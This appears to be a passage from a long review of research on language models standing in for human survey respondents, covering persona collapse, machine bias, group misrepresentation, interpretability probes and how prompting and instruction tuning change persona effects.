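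Boelaert and colleagues found that the social groups favoured by models changed from one model and topic to the next, a pattern they call machine bias. Critics of simulated surveys had mostly worried that models would favour particular groups. The pattern arises because the models gave nearly the same answer for every group. On happiness, the median distance between two groups was 0.033 in Mixtral's answers and 0.115 among real people. A model was more accurate for groups whose real answers were close to its average answer, and this distance explained up to about 95% of the variation in its error.

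This bias is hard to correct because the favoured group depends on the question. If a model always favoured graduates, researchers could estimate the effect and adjust for it. As it is, showing that a model is accurate about happiness is only weak evidence that it will be accurate about trust.

### High accuracy, little structure

Da Silva and colleagues rescored some of the older answers and added six open-weight models with 2 to 31 billion parameters, including versions with extra training on German or Mexican survey answers. They also tested OpenAI's proprietary GPT-5.6 Terra. This gave 164 results, counting each model version, question and method of collecting answers separately. The median score was about 0.83 for accuracy but only about 0.06 for structure, which was the weakest of the three measures in 159 of the 164 results.

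An accuracy of 0.83 is lower than the score from giving every group the survey's overall average, which is between 0.848 and 0.915 depending on the question. Only seven of the 164 results beat this baseline, and the typical model's error was 56% larger than the baseline's. The comparison is demanding, since someone simulating a survey would not know its real average, but it shows how high a model can score without distinguishing between groups.

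Accuracy was worst on the trust question. Because that question has only two answers, the score converts directly into percentage points. The median accuracy was about 0.7, so the models were off by about 30 points for the typical group. Models with errors that large for most groups are unlikely to be right about the whole population.

The newer models without extra training made groups too alike in 43 of their 52 results, including every result on happiness and politics. They made groups too different in the other nine, all on religious attendance or trust. Whether a model flattens or exaggerates differences can therefore depend on the question. The extra differences were mostly in the wrong places, since structure exceeded 0.1 in only one of those nine results.

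Part of the low structure score comes from the survey itself. The groups averaged about 39 respondents, and some had as few as 20. If half the members of each of two groups trust other people, samples of 39 from each would still differ by about 9 percentage points on average by chance. No model can predict such differences, so even a perfect one would score below 1.

Good scores are still possible despite chance, at least where groups differ a lot. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.726 overall on religious attendance. No model that gave full answers, as Terra did, exceeded 0.833 accuracy on that question, so Terra's structure score must have been at least 0.46.

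| Question | GPT-3 (davinci-002) | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Religious attendance | 0.000 | 0.726 |
| Trust in other people | 0.221 | 0.416 |
| Happiness | 0.245 | 0.373 |
| Political position | 0.317 | 0.270 |

These overall scores suggest that newer models have improved, though unevenly. The median of 0.06 mostly describes small open-weight models and should not be used to judge the strongest proprietary ones. Terra's best result fits the earlier finding that models are most accurate on national differences in religion.

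### Whether the attributes improve the answers at all

If a model gives nearly everyone the same answer, removing the persona should make little difference to its answers. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) tested this with more than 70,000 answers that Americans gave to 31 World Values Survey questions. Llama 2 13B and Qwen3 4B answered each question twice, once with up to eight facts about the respondent and once with none. The table gives the percentage of the models' answers that exactly matched the respondent's own. Random guessing would match 27.3%.

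| Respondents | Llama, no persona | Llama, persona | Qwen, no persona | Qwen, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 37.0 | 36.6 | 39.1 | 39.8 |
| Low income | 34.7 | 36.6 | 36.9 | 38.5 |
| Medium income | 37.9 | 36.7 | 39.8 | 40.3 |
| High income | 37.1 | 37.3 | 40.0 | 40.5 |
| Lowest education level | 32.9 | 36.2 | 33.7 | 36.1 |
| Aged 60 or over | 37.4 | 36.7 | 39.6 | 40.5 |

Personas made no consistent difference overall. Results for most questions hardly changed, while a few changed a lot. Taday Morocho and colleagues warn that personas can move errors from one group to another, and that the largest changes occur in small groups. For example, Qwen's match rate for farm owners rose from 33.6% to 39.5%, but the sample contained only four of them.

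In their table, however, both models became more accurate for people with low incomes and for the least educated. The accuracy gap between people with low and medium incomes shrank from 3.2 points to 0.1 in Llama and from 2.9 to 1.8 in Qwen. The improvements for these two groups were not statistically significant, and only 45 people were in the lowest education group. Still, the results do not support a general claim that personas harm disadvantaged groups.

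Both models are small, and Llama 2 is obsolete. The test also rewards matching individuals, which is harder than matching a population.

### Opinions that go together

A simulated population could match the real share of people giving each answer to every question and still be inadequate for some purposes. Suppose half of voters want lower taxes and half want more spending on health. The share who want both could be anything from 0% to 50%, depending on how the two opinions are correlated. A party looking for voters who want both needs to know that share.

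The ten Phi-3 personas that Williams and colleagues tested did not reproduce the links between questions found among real people. Each figure in the table is the correlation between a full set of links and the real set, so 1 would mean the pattern was right.

| Source of the answers | Links between questions | Links between topics |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompts | 0.158 | 0.240 |
| Models trained on each group's Reddit posts | 0.090 | −0.018 |
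| Real answers, shuffled among groups | −0.004 | 0.001 |
| Half the real respondents, compared with the other half | 0.999 | 0.997 |

The bottom row shows that survey noise hardly affects this test, so nearly all of the shortfall comes from the models. But each link is based on only ten groups, and several of them overlap, since a German may also be a woman and a conservative. Each link also describes how the groups' averages move together, which could differ from how opinions combine within one person. A model larger than Phi-3 might also do better.

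### Whether personas fill the range of real people

*The Chameleon's Limit* measures variety without dividing people into groups. Xiao and colleagues treat each persona's answers to the 44-item personality test as a point in 44-dimensional space, then use three metrics to compare these points with the answers of 2,058 real Americans.

Coverage is the share of real people who have a persona nearby. A persona counts as nearby if it is no farther from the person than one of their nearest human neighbours.

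Clustering compares two distances. One is from random points in the space to the nearest persona, and the other is from personas to their own nearest neighbour. If the totals are *U* and *W*, the score is

$$H=\frac{U}{U+W}$$

Evenly scattered personas score about 0.5. If they clump together, each has a close neighbour but most of the space is empty, so the score rises towards 1. For example, the score is 0.75 when random points are three times as far from the nearest persona as personas are from their nearest neighbours.

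Dimensionality is an estimate of the number of independent ways in which neighbouring personas differ. It can be inferred from how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. Doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours on a line and quadruples it on a flat sheet.

| Source of the answers | Coverage | Clustering | Dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
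| Qwen3 4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 0.44 | 0.68 | 5.8 |
| HER-32B | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

No model comes near people on coverage, clustering and dimensionality together. Qwen3 4B produces personas close to 80% of real people, but those personas differ in only half as many ways as people do. CoSER-Llama-8B chose the middle option for 83.7% of its answers. MiniMax-M2-Her would look best if judged only on clustering and dimensionality, but its personas, though varied, are hardly ever close to a real person. Personas that answered at random would produce a similar result.

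Xiao and colleagues call this loss of differences persona collapse. Some of the clustering may come from their prompts, which allowed only three levels of each personality trait, while real people can fall anywhere in between. The coverage figures also slightly favor people, because the human sample is compared with itself and so scores 1.00. But the profiles also differed in 21 other attributes, so neither problem explains why the personas vary in so few ways.

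Adding personas does not help much. Increasing the number from 50 to 1,100 raised coverage and dimensionality only a little and moved clustering further from 0.5. People's coverage levelled off quickly at a much higher value.

The same limit applies to an ordinary poll question. Suppose a model's estimate is off by 8 percentage points for a share that is really near 50%. The usual margin of error would be about 10 points with 100 personas and about 1 point with 10,000, but the estimate would still be off by about 8 points. A large synthetic sample can therefore look much more accurate than it is.

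### Pollsters and firms in 2026

Commercial interest has grown despite these results. *Frontiers in Making up People* (Recht, 2026) describes several popular startups and hundreds of research papers on simulated respondents. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) reports on AI focus groups for political campaigns. In MIT Sloan's *Generative AI as a tool for market research*, John Horton of MIT argues that market research is essentially a prediction problem and that organisations should consider simulating the effects of decisions before making them.

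The best-known commercial result is from Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs. They compared simulated shoppers with 9,300 human responses to 57 surveys about personal-care products, and reported that the simulated shoppers achieved about 90% of the reliability of the human surveys. *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this does not mean the method predicts purchases with 90% accuracy. The surveys asked how willing people were to buy a product, not whether they bought it.

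Simulated populations have done less well in political tests. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports that simulated versions of real people estimated American public opinion poorly in Pew Research Center tests, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A companion report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), adds that the simulations tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers nearly universal.

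The November midterm elections made it possible to check synthetic data against real votes. According to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, synthetic data missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points across 14 Senate races, while polling averages from the same day missed it by 6.4. Both figures are root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to large misses. Verasight sells access to human respondents, so it has an interest in the result.

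The gap is also modest. Missing a margin by 8.3 points amounts to missing one candidate's share by about 4, which is roughly the sampling error of a perfectly random poll of 145 voters. By the same calculation, the polling averages were about as accurate as such a poll of 244. With only 14 races, the difference could be partly luck. Voting is an easy case for simulation because party predicts it so well.

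Simulated survey answers need to be checked against human data, because repeating a simulation only shows whether its results are consistent. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) summarises a study in which ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini generated 21 sets of answers about plant-based meat, alongside three human surveys. The synthetic results became consistent with one another over three weeks, but they did not match the human results as closely.

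### Which uses survive

Overall averages are the most defensible output, especially for broad populations and familiar questions. Pew's results and the 30-point errors on trust show that even these averages need checking. Machine bias limits what a check can establish, because a model that does well on last year's questions may do badly on this year's.

The purpose of a simulation also matters. Recht distinguishes between forecasts, which predict future events, and measurements, which estimate something that exists now. Forecasting an election doesn't require interviewing voters if another method works, and the result will show whether the forecast was right. A claim about what people currently think of a new policy can be tested only by asking them. In *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters*, Greenwood (2026) similarly accepts that simulations may offer some useful predictions for campaign research,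 but stresses that synthetic respondents differ fundamentally from people.

Piloting a survey is a safer use of simulated respondents because real people will answer the final version. Simulated respondents could reveal a missing answer option or an ambiguous instruction, and a false alarm would waste only a few minutes. They may still miss problems that confuse people. None of the population studies above tests how well simulated respondents find bad questions, so the case for piloting with them depends on their mistakes doing little harm.

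Subgroup estimates are much harder to defend. A simulated survey may have the right national figure, but its breakdown by age, class or race depends on the structure that most of the tested models failed to reproduce. In da Silva and colleagues' results, the overall score varied far more between age groups and between kinds of employment than between men and women. Models can also get the direction of a difference wrong, as two did when they made older Italians lonelier than younger ones, so claims about poor or older people need human data.

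Product tests can fail in the same way when one kind of simulated user represents all users. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had real and simulated customers ask a GPT-4o shopping agent to complete tasks such as returning an order. The simulated customers had no assigned identity. The researchers compared the agent's success rates with the two kinds of customer at each of six difficulty levels, then averaged the gaps.

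The average gap was 11.7 percentage points for Americans who spoke Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, a dialect that many Black Americans use. The agent also succeeded less often with the second group (39.4% of the time, against 50.6%), and 33.4% of the time with those aged 55 or over, though there were only 22 of them. The simulated customers were more polite than real ones and asked more questions. A company that tested its agent only on simulated customers would not discover that it served some customers worse than others.

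### The harm of speaking for a group

When a simulation stands in for a group's opinions in research or policy, errors can harm that group, whereas a wrong estimate of how many people like a toothpaste mainly hurts the company that relied on it. Arif Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues separate two risks in *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*. One is invalid science, because the answers do not capture what the researchers are studying. The other is epistemic injustice, which occurs when models systematically misrepresent certain groups in their role as sources of knowledge.

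Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, looked at whether models describe a group as outsiders see it. A model might do this because, in the text it learns from, a group is often named by outsiders writing about it, while members seldom mention their identity when they write about something else.

To test this, they recruited 3,200 Americans and covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered open questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers checked which set of answers the models' text resembled more. They tested four models from 2023 (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two 7-billion-parameter models) using six measures of similarity, which gives 24 comparisons per question.

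When asked what it is like to belong to a group, the models gave answers significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On two questions where identity was relevant but not the subject, such as immigration, this happened most often for non-binary people, in 32 of 48 comparisons. The effect did not appear when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive, because the answers differed little between identities.

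The result for White people shows that the problem extends beyond minorities. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson suggest that White people rarely mention their race because they regard it as the norm, so other people write much of the text that mentions it. But the researchers consider the harm greater for groups that others have often spoken for. They cite research in which sighted people wore blindfolds to imitate blindness. They also cite the influence of relatives and carers who have favoured medical treatment for autism over the inclusion and reduced stigma that autistic people wanted.

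GPT-4 repeated this kind of mistake. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it wrote about being unable to see "the images of crowds at the border". A blind person's opinion on immigration may have nothing to do with blindness. A policymaker who read a hundred such answers would learn what outsiders associate with the disability, but might believe that blind people had been consulted.

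These counts come from obsolete models, so they do not show how often current ones make the mistake. More accurate models would reduce the misrepresentation, but they would not give the people concerned any say in the research. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson accept that simulations may be justified when they supplement human participants (as in a pilot study), when a human study would cost too much, or when taking part would expose people to distressing material.

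## Whether the model lacks the information or does not use it

When a simulated group's answers barely differ from everyone else's, the model may either lack information about how the groups differ or have that information but give answers that don't reflect it. The second case resembles what *Inside-Out*, a study of factual questions, calls hidden knowledge, where a model's internal computations separate right answers from wrong ones better than its output probabilities do.

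GPT-5.6 Terra seems to have the information but not use it, since it estimated the age gap in loneliness among Italians far better than its personas reproduced it. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) found a similar gap on World Values Survey questions. They had Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.1 70B and OLMo 3.1 32B answer as a typical person from each of 66 countries and regions, then state what percentage of people there would choose each option. The most likely answer differed between the two methods on 37% of questions. The stated percentages were also closer to the real answers, with similarity scores of 0.84 to 0.88, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for the personas.

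However, most of that advantage came from the spread of the answers. People in a real population give different answers, and the stated percentages are also spread over the options, but the personas put most of their probability on one or two. When Liu and colleagues compared only the most popular option, the two methods did about equally well. Evenly spread percentages can also match a country by accident. With no country named, OLMo's percentages matched Mongolia better than almost anywhere else, because Mongolians' real answers are spread almost evenly over the options.

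### A map of groups inside the model

Researchers can also examine the model's internal state. A language model turns each word of a prompt into long lists of numbers, updates them layer by layer, and converts the last list into probabilities for the next word. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, distinguishes three properties that information about groups might have:

- It is readable if a simple statistical model can predict a group's survey answers from the numbers.
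- It is faithfully arranged if groups with similar opinions have similar numbers and groups with different opinions have different ones.
- It is used if changing it changes the model's answers.

The main evidence for the first property comes from *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, in which Jahanparast, Hong and Chang studied 22 demographic groups. Predictions based on the models' internal numbers matched people's answers 52% to 66% better than the models' own outputs did. They traced the gap to the final step, which converts the numbers into probabilities for words.

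Robbani tested the second property on Mistral-7B, a small base model from 2023. The method has four steps:

1. Take 169 groups of Americans from Pew surveys, each defined by two attributes, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29.
2. For every two groups defined by the same kinds of attributes, calculate the average earth mover's distance between their real answers to up to 300 questions.
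3. Describe each group to the model without asking a question, record the internal numbers, and calculate how far apart they are for the same two groups.
4. Rank the pairs of groups from closest to farthest on both measures, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

Suppose the survey distance is 0.1 between young and older Democrats, 0.3 between older Democrats and older Republicans, and 0.4 between young Democrats and older Republicans. If the model's distances for these pairs are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09, the order is the same, so the correlation is 1 even though the model's distances are smaller. If the model's first two distances were swapped, the correlation would be 0.5.

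The measurements covered 1,089 places in the model, including 1,024 attention heads, which are components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. With so many to choose from, the best head would show a sizable correlation even by chance. When Robbani shuffled the groups, the best correlation could still reach 0.34 to 0.46, depending on the attributes. To correct for this, the head used for each correlation in the table was chosen on one part of the data and scored on another. The last two columns come from a separate test of whether the model uses the information.

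| Attributes | Correlation between internal and survey distances | Movement when the identity changes, base model | Movement when the identity changes, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.59–0.63 | 2.6% | 3.4% |
| Education and income | 0.58–0.63 | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Religion and party | 0.50–0.52 | 1.6% | 3.4% |
| Race and party | 0.41–0.52 | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Race and ideology | 0.30–0.41 | 9.2% | 9.9% |
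| Race and religion | 0.21–0.32 | 1.2% | 2.9% |

The internal map is most accurate for the political and socioeconomic pairs and least accurate for race with religion, which was also Qwen3-8B-Base's worst pair. Part of the match comes from wording, because neighbouring income brackets have similar names and the people in them have similar opinions. In one head that did well across all six pairs, removing the effect of similar wording lowered the correlation for education with income from 0.67 to 0.35 but hardly changed it for religion with party.

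Each correlation also combines two attributes. If party divides people's opinions more than age does, a model that separated Democrats from Republicans but ignored age could still have a high correlation for age and party combined. The 0.63 correlation is therefore not evidence that the model represents age accurately.

### Whether the answers depend on the map

To test the third property, Robbani replaced the whole identity in the prompt and measured whether the answers moved towards the new group. With *p* for the model's answers, *h* for the real ones, and A and B for the old and new groups,

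$$\text{shift}=\mathrm{EMD}(p_A,h_B)-\mathrm{EMD}(p_B,h_B)$$

Changing the entire identity shifted the model's answers by an average of about 0.004 points on the answer scale, less than 2% of their error of about 0.37 points. In one example, two age groups differed by 11 percentage points in the survey but by 1.7 in the model's answers.

This measure can make a persona look less influential than it is. Suppose that group A's real average is 2 and group B's is 3, and that the model is one point too high for both, answering 3 as A and 4 as B. The model gets the difference between the groups right. But its answer as A equals B's real average, while its answer as B is one point above it, so the shift towards B is −1. The shift towards A is +1, and the two shifts average to zero.

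The percentages in the table should avoid this problem, since Robbani describes them as how far the predicted answers themselves moved. They average 3.2% for the base model and 3.9% for the instruction-tuned version, still very little. For age and party, the base model's 2.6% amounts to about 0.009 points. Predicting each group's answers from the average of the other groups' real answers gives an error of about 0.13 points, a rough measure of how much the groups differ. By that standard, changing the persona moved the answers less than a tenth as far as it should have.

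Robbani also changed the model's internal numbers directly, using a technique called activation patching. The researcher runs the model on one persona, copies the numbers from all the heads in a layer at the word that names the identity, and inserts them at the same point while the model processes another persona. If the answers then move towards the first persona's group, the copied information affects the answers.

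An accurate map of groups does not guarantee that the model uses it. Patching had its clearest effect for race and ideology, where patching the eleventh layer achieved 42% of the effect of changing the prompt, even though the model's map of these groups is one of its weaker ones. For education and income, where the map is among the best, patching had no reliable effect at any layer.

The tests that found no effect are weaker evidence than the one that did. Each test used only 12 pairs of groups, and nearly all changed one layer at a time, so a model that stores the same information in several layers might be unaffected. Jahanparast and colleagues did move models' answers closer to particular groups, or further away, by manipulating internal features that encode those groups. Information about groups can evidently affect the output, even if it normally has little influence.

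The map also weakens once the prompt contains a question. In the head that did well on all six pairs, the correlation for education and income fell from 0.67 to 0.10 by the time the model was about to answer, and the correlation for age and party fell from 0.67 to 0.39. Only the correlation for race and religion rose. This complicates the idea that the model has information about how groups differ but does not use it, because some of that information may no longer be present in the same form when the model answers.

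### Why a closer prediction can put groups in the wrong order

The 128 numbers from that one head nevertheless contain useful information. Robbani trained a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts a group's answers to a question from the head's numbers, and tested it on groups left out of its training. Its predictions were 21% to 31% closer to the survey than the model's own answers. But when the probe ranked the groups on a single question, the average correlation with the survey's ranking was only −0.05 to 0.07, no better than the 0.06 to 0.11 for the model's own answers. A second survey of the same groups would be expected to correlate with the first at 0.81 to 0.86.

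Both results can be true. Suppose that 60%, 65% and 70% of people in three groups agree with a statement, and the model answers 30% for all three. A probe that predicts 66%, 65% and 64% is much more accurate than the model, although it ranks the groups in reverse order. The probe has learned roughly how Americans in general answer the question, which it could do because its training data included other groups' real answers to the same questions.

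The averages fit this explanation. For age and party, the model's answers were off by an average of 0.300 points and the probe's by 0.211. Giving every group the average of the other groups' real answers, with no information about who was answering, was more accurate than either, with an error of 0.133.

The map doesn't determine the order either. Young Democrats and older Republicans tend to be far apart on it over hundreds of questions, but distance alone doesn't show which group is more likely to agree with a particular statement.

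These results support a narrower version of the second explanation. Mistral-7B's internal state contains more information about public opinion than its answers do, but there is little sign that it contains the group differences needed for a single survey question. The 52% to 66% improvement that Jahanparast and colleagues found may also come partly from general knowledge of how people answer each question.

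### What instruction tuning does to the effect of a profile

*Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) points out that most studies reporting persona collapse tested mainly or only models that had finished their training. These studies therefore cannot show whether that training caused the collapse. Comparing a base model with its own instruction-tuned version is more informative, because the tuned version started as the base model.

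Occhipinti and colleagues tested 11 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, plus one model available only as an instruction-tuned version. Adding a demographic profile brought 10 of the 11 base models closer to the group it described. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, it helped five, made no difference to two and made five worse. The base models' average gain rose from 0.014 to 0.032 on the measure that ignores how widely a model spreads its probability, so wider spread does not fully explain the gain.

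The base models were still less accurate than the instruction-tuned models. Without any profile, the instruction-tuned models scored 0.077 higher, more than five times the improvement that a profile gave the base models. Larger instruction-tuned models also matched people better, but model size was almost unrelated to how much a profile helped.

Nor did base models reliably know more about the groups. Adding them to the earlier comparison of average ratings (Black minus White, on a scale from 0 to 1) gives mixed results:

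| Task | People | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | +0.070 | +0.075 | +0.106 |
| Politeness | +0.029 | −0.032 | −0.048 |
| Intimacy | +0.043 | +0.019 | +0.047 |

The base models were nearly right about offensiveness, but they too reversed the difference for politeness, and they did worse than the instruction-tuned models on intimacy. Their offensiveness ratings improved because they had been too high, and most profiles lowered them whichever group was named.

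Occhipinti and colleagues identify instruction tuning as the likely reason profiles help with some groups and hurt with others. Their design supports this, but the instruction-tuned models received the prompt in chat format and the base models received it as plain text, so the format may have contributed.

### Which attributes training amplifies

In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined many more attributes, 57 in all, from age, gender and country to risk tolerance, sleep quality and hobbies. They used seven pairs of open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each comparison used two prompts that differed in one attribute, such as high or low risk tolerance, and asked the model to choose between two answers.

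They measured the effect of an attribute as the change in the log odds of the first answer. If *P* is the probability of that answer, the log odds are

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

A persona that raises the probability from 50% to 73% raises the log odds from 0 to about 1, so its effect is 1.

Training can weaken one attribute's influence on a model's choices while strengthening that of others. In OLMo-3, the first stage of training after the base model, which uses example answers, amplified 157 of 171 effects, counting each attribute separately for opinions, decisions and social judgments. But the effects of gender shrank in all three areas. That might be an improvement if men and women mostly agree on these questions, but the study has no human answers to them.

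The next stage trained OLMo-3 on pairs of better and worse answers. Overall, it changed the effects about as much as the first stage did, but much more uniformly. Multiplying every effect by the same number removed 73% of the squared error that came from assuming no change, compared with 3% for the first stage. Even in the first stage, giving each attribute its own multiplier for each kind of task reduced the typical prediction error on new questions by only about 4%.

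The type of training also doesn't determine the size of the effects. Across the seven pairs, the average effect after training ranged from 0.76 to almost 5 times its size in the base model. Instruction tuning made most of these models more responsive to personas, but not all of them.

Attributes had far less influence inside a detailed profile than alone. When Zhou and colleagues added a trait to a long description of a person, or replaced one already there, the trait had 2% to 10% of its standalone effect in base models and about 9% to 13% in the trained models for which they give figures. This may help explain why models express so few of the attributes in a long persona prompt. The other attributes may compete with the trait, or the model may give less weight to one line in a prompt of up to 3,800 tokens. The experiment does not distinguish between these causes.

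### When the more responsive model is the less accurate one

A persona can change a model's answers a great deal without making them more realistic. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues compared the answers of different versions of eight models with those of American men and women and of four age groups. For six of the eight models, the version that responded more to the persona matched people less well. For Qwen3.5, the more responsive version matched people better, and the result for Mistral was inconclusive.

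The main problem was overconfidence. Dividing all of a model's log odds by one well-chosen number makes its probabilities less extreme, and this removed almost all of the difference between the versions. But this rescaling cannot correct the order of the groups. For example, a model might give men a 95% chance of agreeing and women 90%, when the real figures are 55% and 60%. Dividing the log odds by 8 changes the model's figures to 59% and 57%. Both are now close to the real figures, but the model still wrongly rates men as more likely to agree than women.

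Zhou and colleagues therefore also tested whether models got the direction right for 141 real differences between groups defined by religious attendance, marital status, volunteering or living in a metropolitan area. They found these differences in one half of the survey's respondents, and 95% had the same direction in the other half. The base models got 54% to 70% right and the trained models 57% to 70%; guessing would give 50%. Training changed the score by a statistically significant amount only for Llama 3.1, from 54% to 70%.

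Most of the failure thus exists before instruction tuning. This agrees with the Mistral-7B results, in which the base version hardly changed its answers when the identity changed. The instruction-tuned version's answers moved in the right direction slightly more often, but were nearly twice as far from people's answers overall.

### The missing experiment

Patching one small model, Mistral-7B, supports the causal claim that information about race and ideology in its eleventh layer affects its answers. The matched pairs support the claim that something in the training changed how personas affect answers, but they do not identify what, because developers change the data and the method together. Comparing successive versions of OLMo-3 narrows the cause to a stage of training, but not to the data or the method used in that stage.

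None of these designs shows that greater responsiveness itself makes a model less accurate. In all eight comparisons with people, the more responsive version had been trained, so some other effect of training could explain any loss of accuracy.

A better experiment would train several copies of one base model identically except for one factor, such as the number of examples in which the assistant plays a persona. Researchers would measure how accurately each copy arranges the groups internally, how far its answers move when the identity changes, and how often it gets the direction of real differences right. If all the copies arranged the groups equally accurately, but those whose answers moved more also got more of the directions right, the original model probably had the information but failed to use it. If the copies whose answers moved more only made larger mistakes, the information was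 probably missing.

The experiment should also include free text. The internal tests described here all used multiple-choice answers, so they do not explain why personas so rarely name their class in an introduction. Researchers could patch the information about class while the model writes an introduction, then ask raters whether the speaker's apparent class has changed.

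## Whether better prompts or further training restore lost attributes

Researchers have tried rewording persona prompts, choosing attributes more carefully, adding more of them and training the models further. Several of these methods change which attributes show in the text or bring a population's average answer closer to reality, but there is much less evidence that they restore the differences between real groups. For example, a better prompt might make the retired cleaner mention her class in every introduction, but it would still have failed if her survey answers matched a company director's or differed from them in the wrong direction.

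### Rewording the prompt

Lutz and colleagues tested whether a prompt's wording matters when the attributes stay the same. They combined three ways of assigning the role (a direct instruction, a third-person description and an interview) with three ways of signalling identity (an ordinary label, a questionnaire-style field and a title with a surname). Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, OLMo 2 7B and 32B, and Gemma 3 27B played people from 15 combinations of race and gender. The models wrote self-descriptions and social media bios, and for eight of these groups they also answered 100 survey questions.

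Interviews and names produced the least stereotyped self-descriptions. The researchers counted the words that each group used significantly more often than white or male personas did, and these two wordings gave the lowest counts in all five models. Replacing a label with a name also made the groups' counts more alike, reducing their standard deviation by 3.2 to 11.4 words, depending on the model. Replacing a direct instruction with an interview reduced it by 2.6 to 10.0.

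The models sometimes switched from English to another language when they played Hispanic personas, although the prompts were entirely in English. The table shows the percentage of self-descriptions in another language when the prompt used an ordinary label such as "Hispanic woman".

| Model | Direct instruction | Third person | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.3 | 2.8 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.3 | 74.2 | 0.0 |
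| OLMo 2 7B | 31.0 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 72.2 | 98.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.5 | 69.5 | 0.0 |

The interview stopped this in four models but made it more common in Llama 3.1 8B. Names nearly eliminated it in all five.

Wording had a much smaller effect on opinions. With a label, the answers of OLMo 2 7B, the most accurate of the five models, were an average distance of 0.14 from the matching group's survey answers after a direct instruction and 0.12 after an interview. With a name instead of a label, the distance stayed at 0.14, even after an interview. Random answers would score 0.25.

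Names therefore removed stereotyped words without bringing the persona's opinions closer to the group's. One reason may be that the models did not always recognise the group. Given surnames common among Black Americans, they sometimes wrote about French people, such as a "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" from Paris. If a model does not recognise a persona's race, the text will contain no stereotypes about that race, but it will not express the race either.

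The interview's gain of 0.02 may also have little to do with group differences. The score compares each persona with its own group, so any wording that made the model less certain of every answer could improve the score for every group. Overconfidence was a serious problem in this test. Llama 3.3 70B put more than 99.9% of its probability on a single option in 88% of cases, and scored worse than random guessing even though it identified the majority view well. The interview format also doesn't help on every task. When Occhipinti and colleagues used it for ratings of comments, emails and tweets, the match worsened on average for all 16 groups they tested.

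### Choosing attributes to suit the question

A prompt may work better if it includes only attributes that bear on the question. In *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which irrelevant details, such as names and favourite colours, lowered models' accuracy by up to 30 percentage points on tasks with right answers. They tested several ways of selecting attributes on six Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, using four surveys from the United States and Germany.

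From each survey they took 20 questions, half of which divided people as much as possible and half as little as possible. For questions with unordered options, they measured division with normalised entropy:

$$\frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\log_2 p_i}{\log_2 n}$$

Here *n* is the number of options and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of people who choose option *i*. An even split on a yes-or-no question scores 1, and a 95% to 5% split scores 0.29. Each of six methods then selected five facts about the respondents for the persona prompt. Two asked the language model which facts mattered, and the other four used survey statistics or the similarity between questions.

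Attributes selected statistically worked better than those the models selected. The simulated population came closest to the real one when the prompt contained the attributes that correlated best with people's answers, or those that a conventional prediction program relied on most. The models' selections also varied between runs. Even Llama 3.3 70B, the most consistent model when selecting a set of five, included the attribute it selected most often in only 58% of runs on average.

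Personas worked better on divisive questions than on questions where people mostly agreed, while models without personas did better where people agreed. Fröhling and colleagues interpret this as a sign that relevant attributes help a model reproduce real variation. But they compared answers only across the whole population, and random answers could also improve that match. If half of people support a policy and a model without a persona always supports it, personas that made the model answer at random would bring it closer to the population, even though its answers would have nothing to do with the attributes. Well-correlated attributes worked better, which suggests that the improvement was not all random, but the researchers would need to compare answers group by group to find out how much of it came from the attributes.

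To calculate which facts correlate with the answers, a researcher needs real answers to the question being simulated. Fröhling and colleagues suggest using existing data on the same question or a similar one, but such data is harder to find for a new policy or product.

*Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) builds personas from records of behaviour and finds that a detailed profile is not enough. The type of behaviour recorded and matching each persona to the right group also matter, and the people in the records must resemble those in the survey.

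### What happens as attributes accumulate

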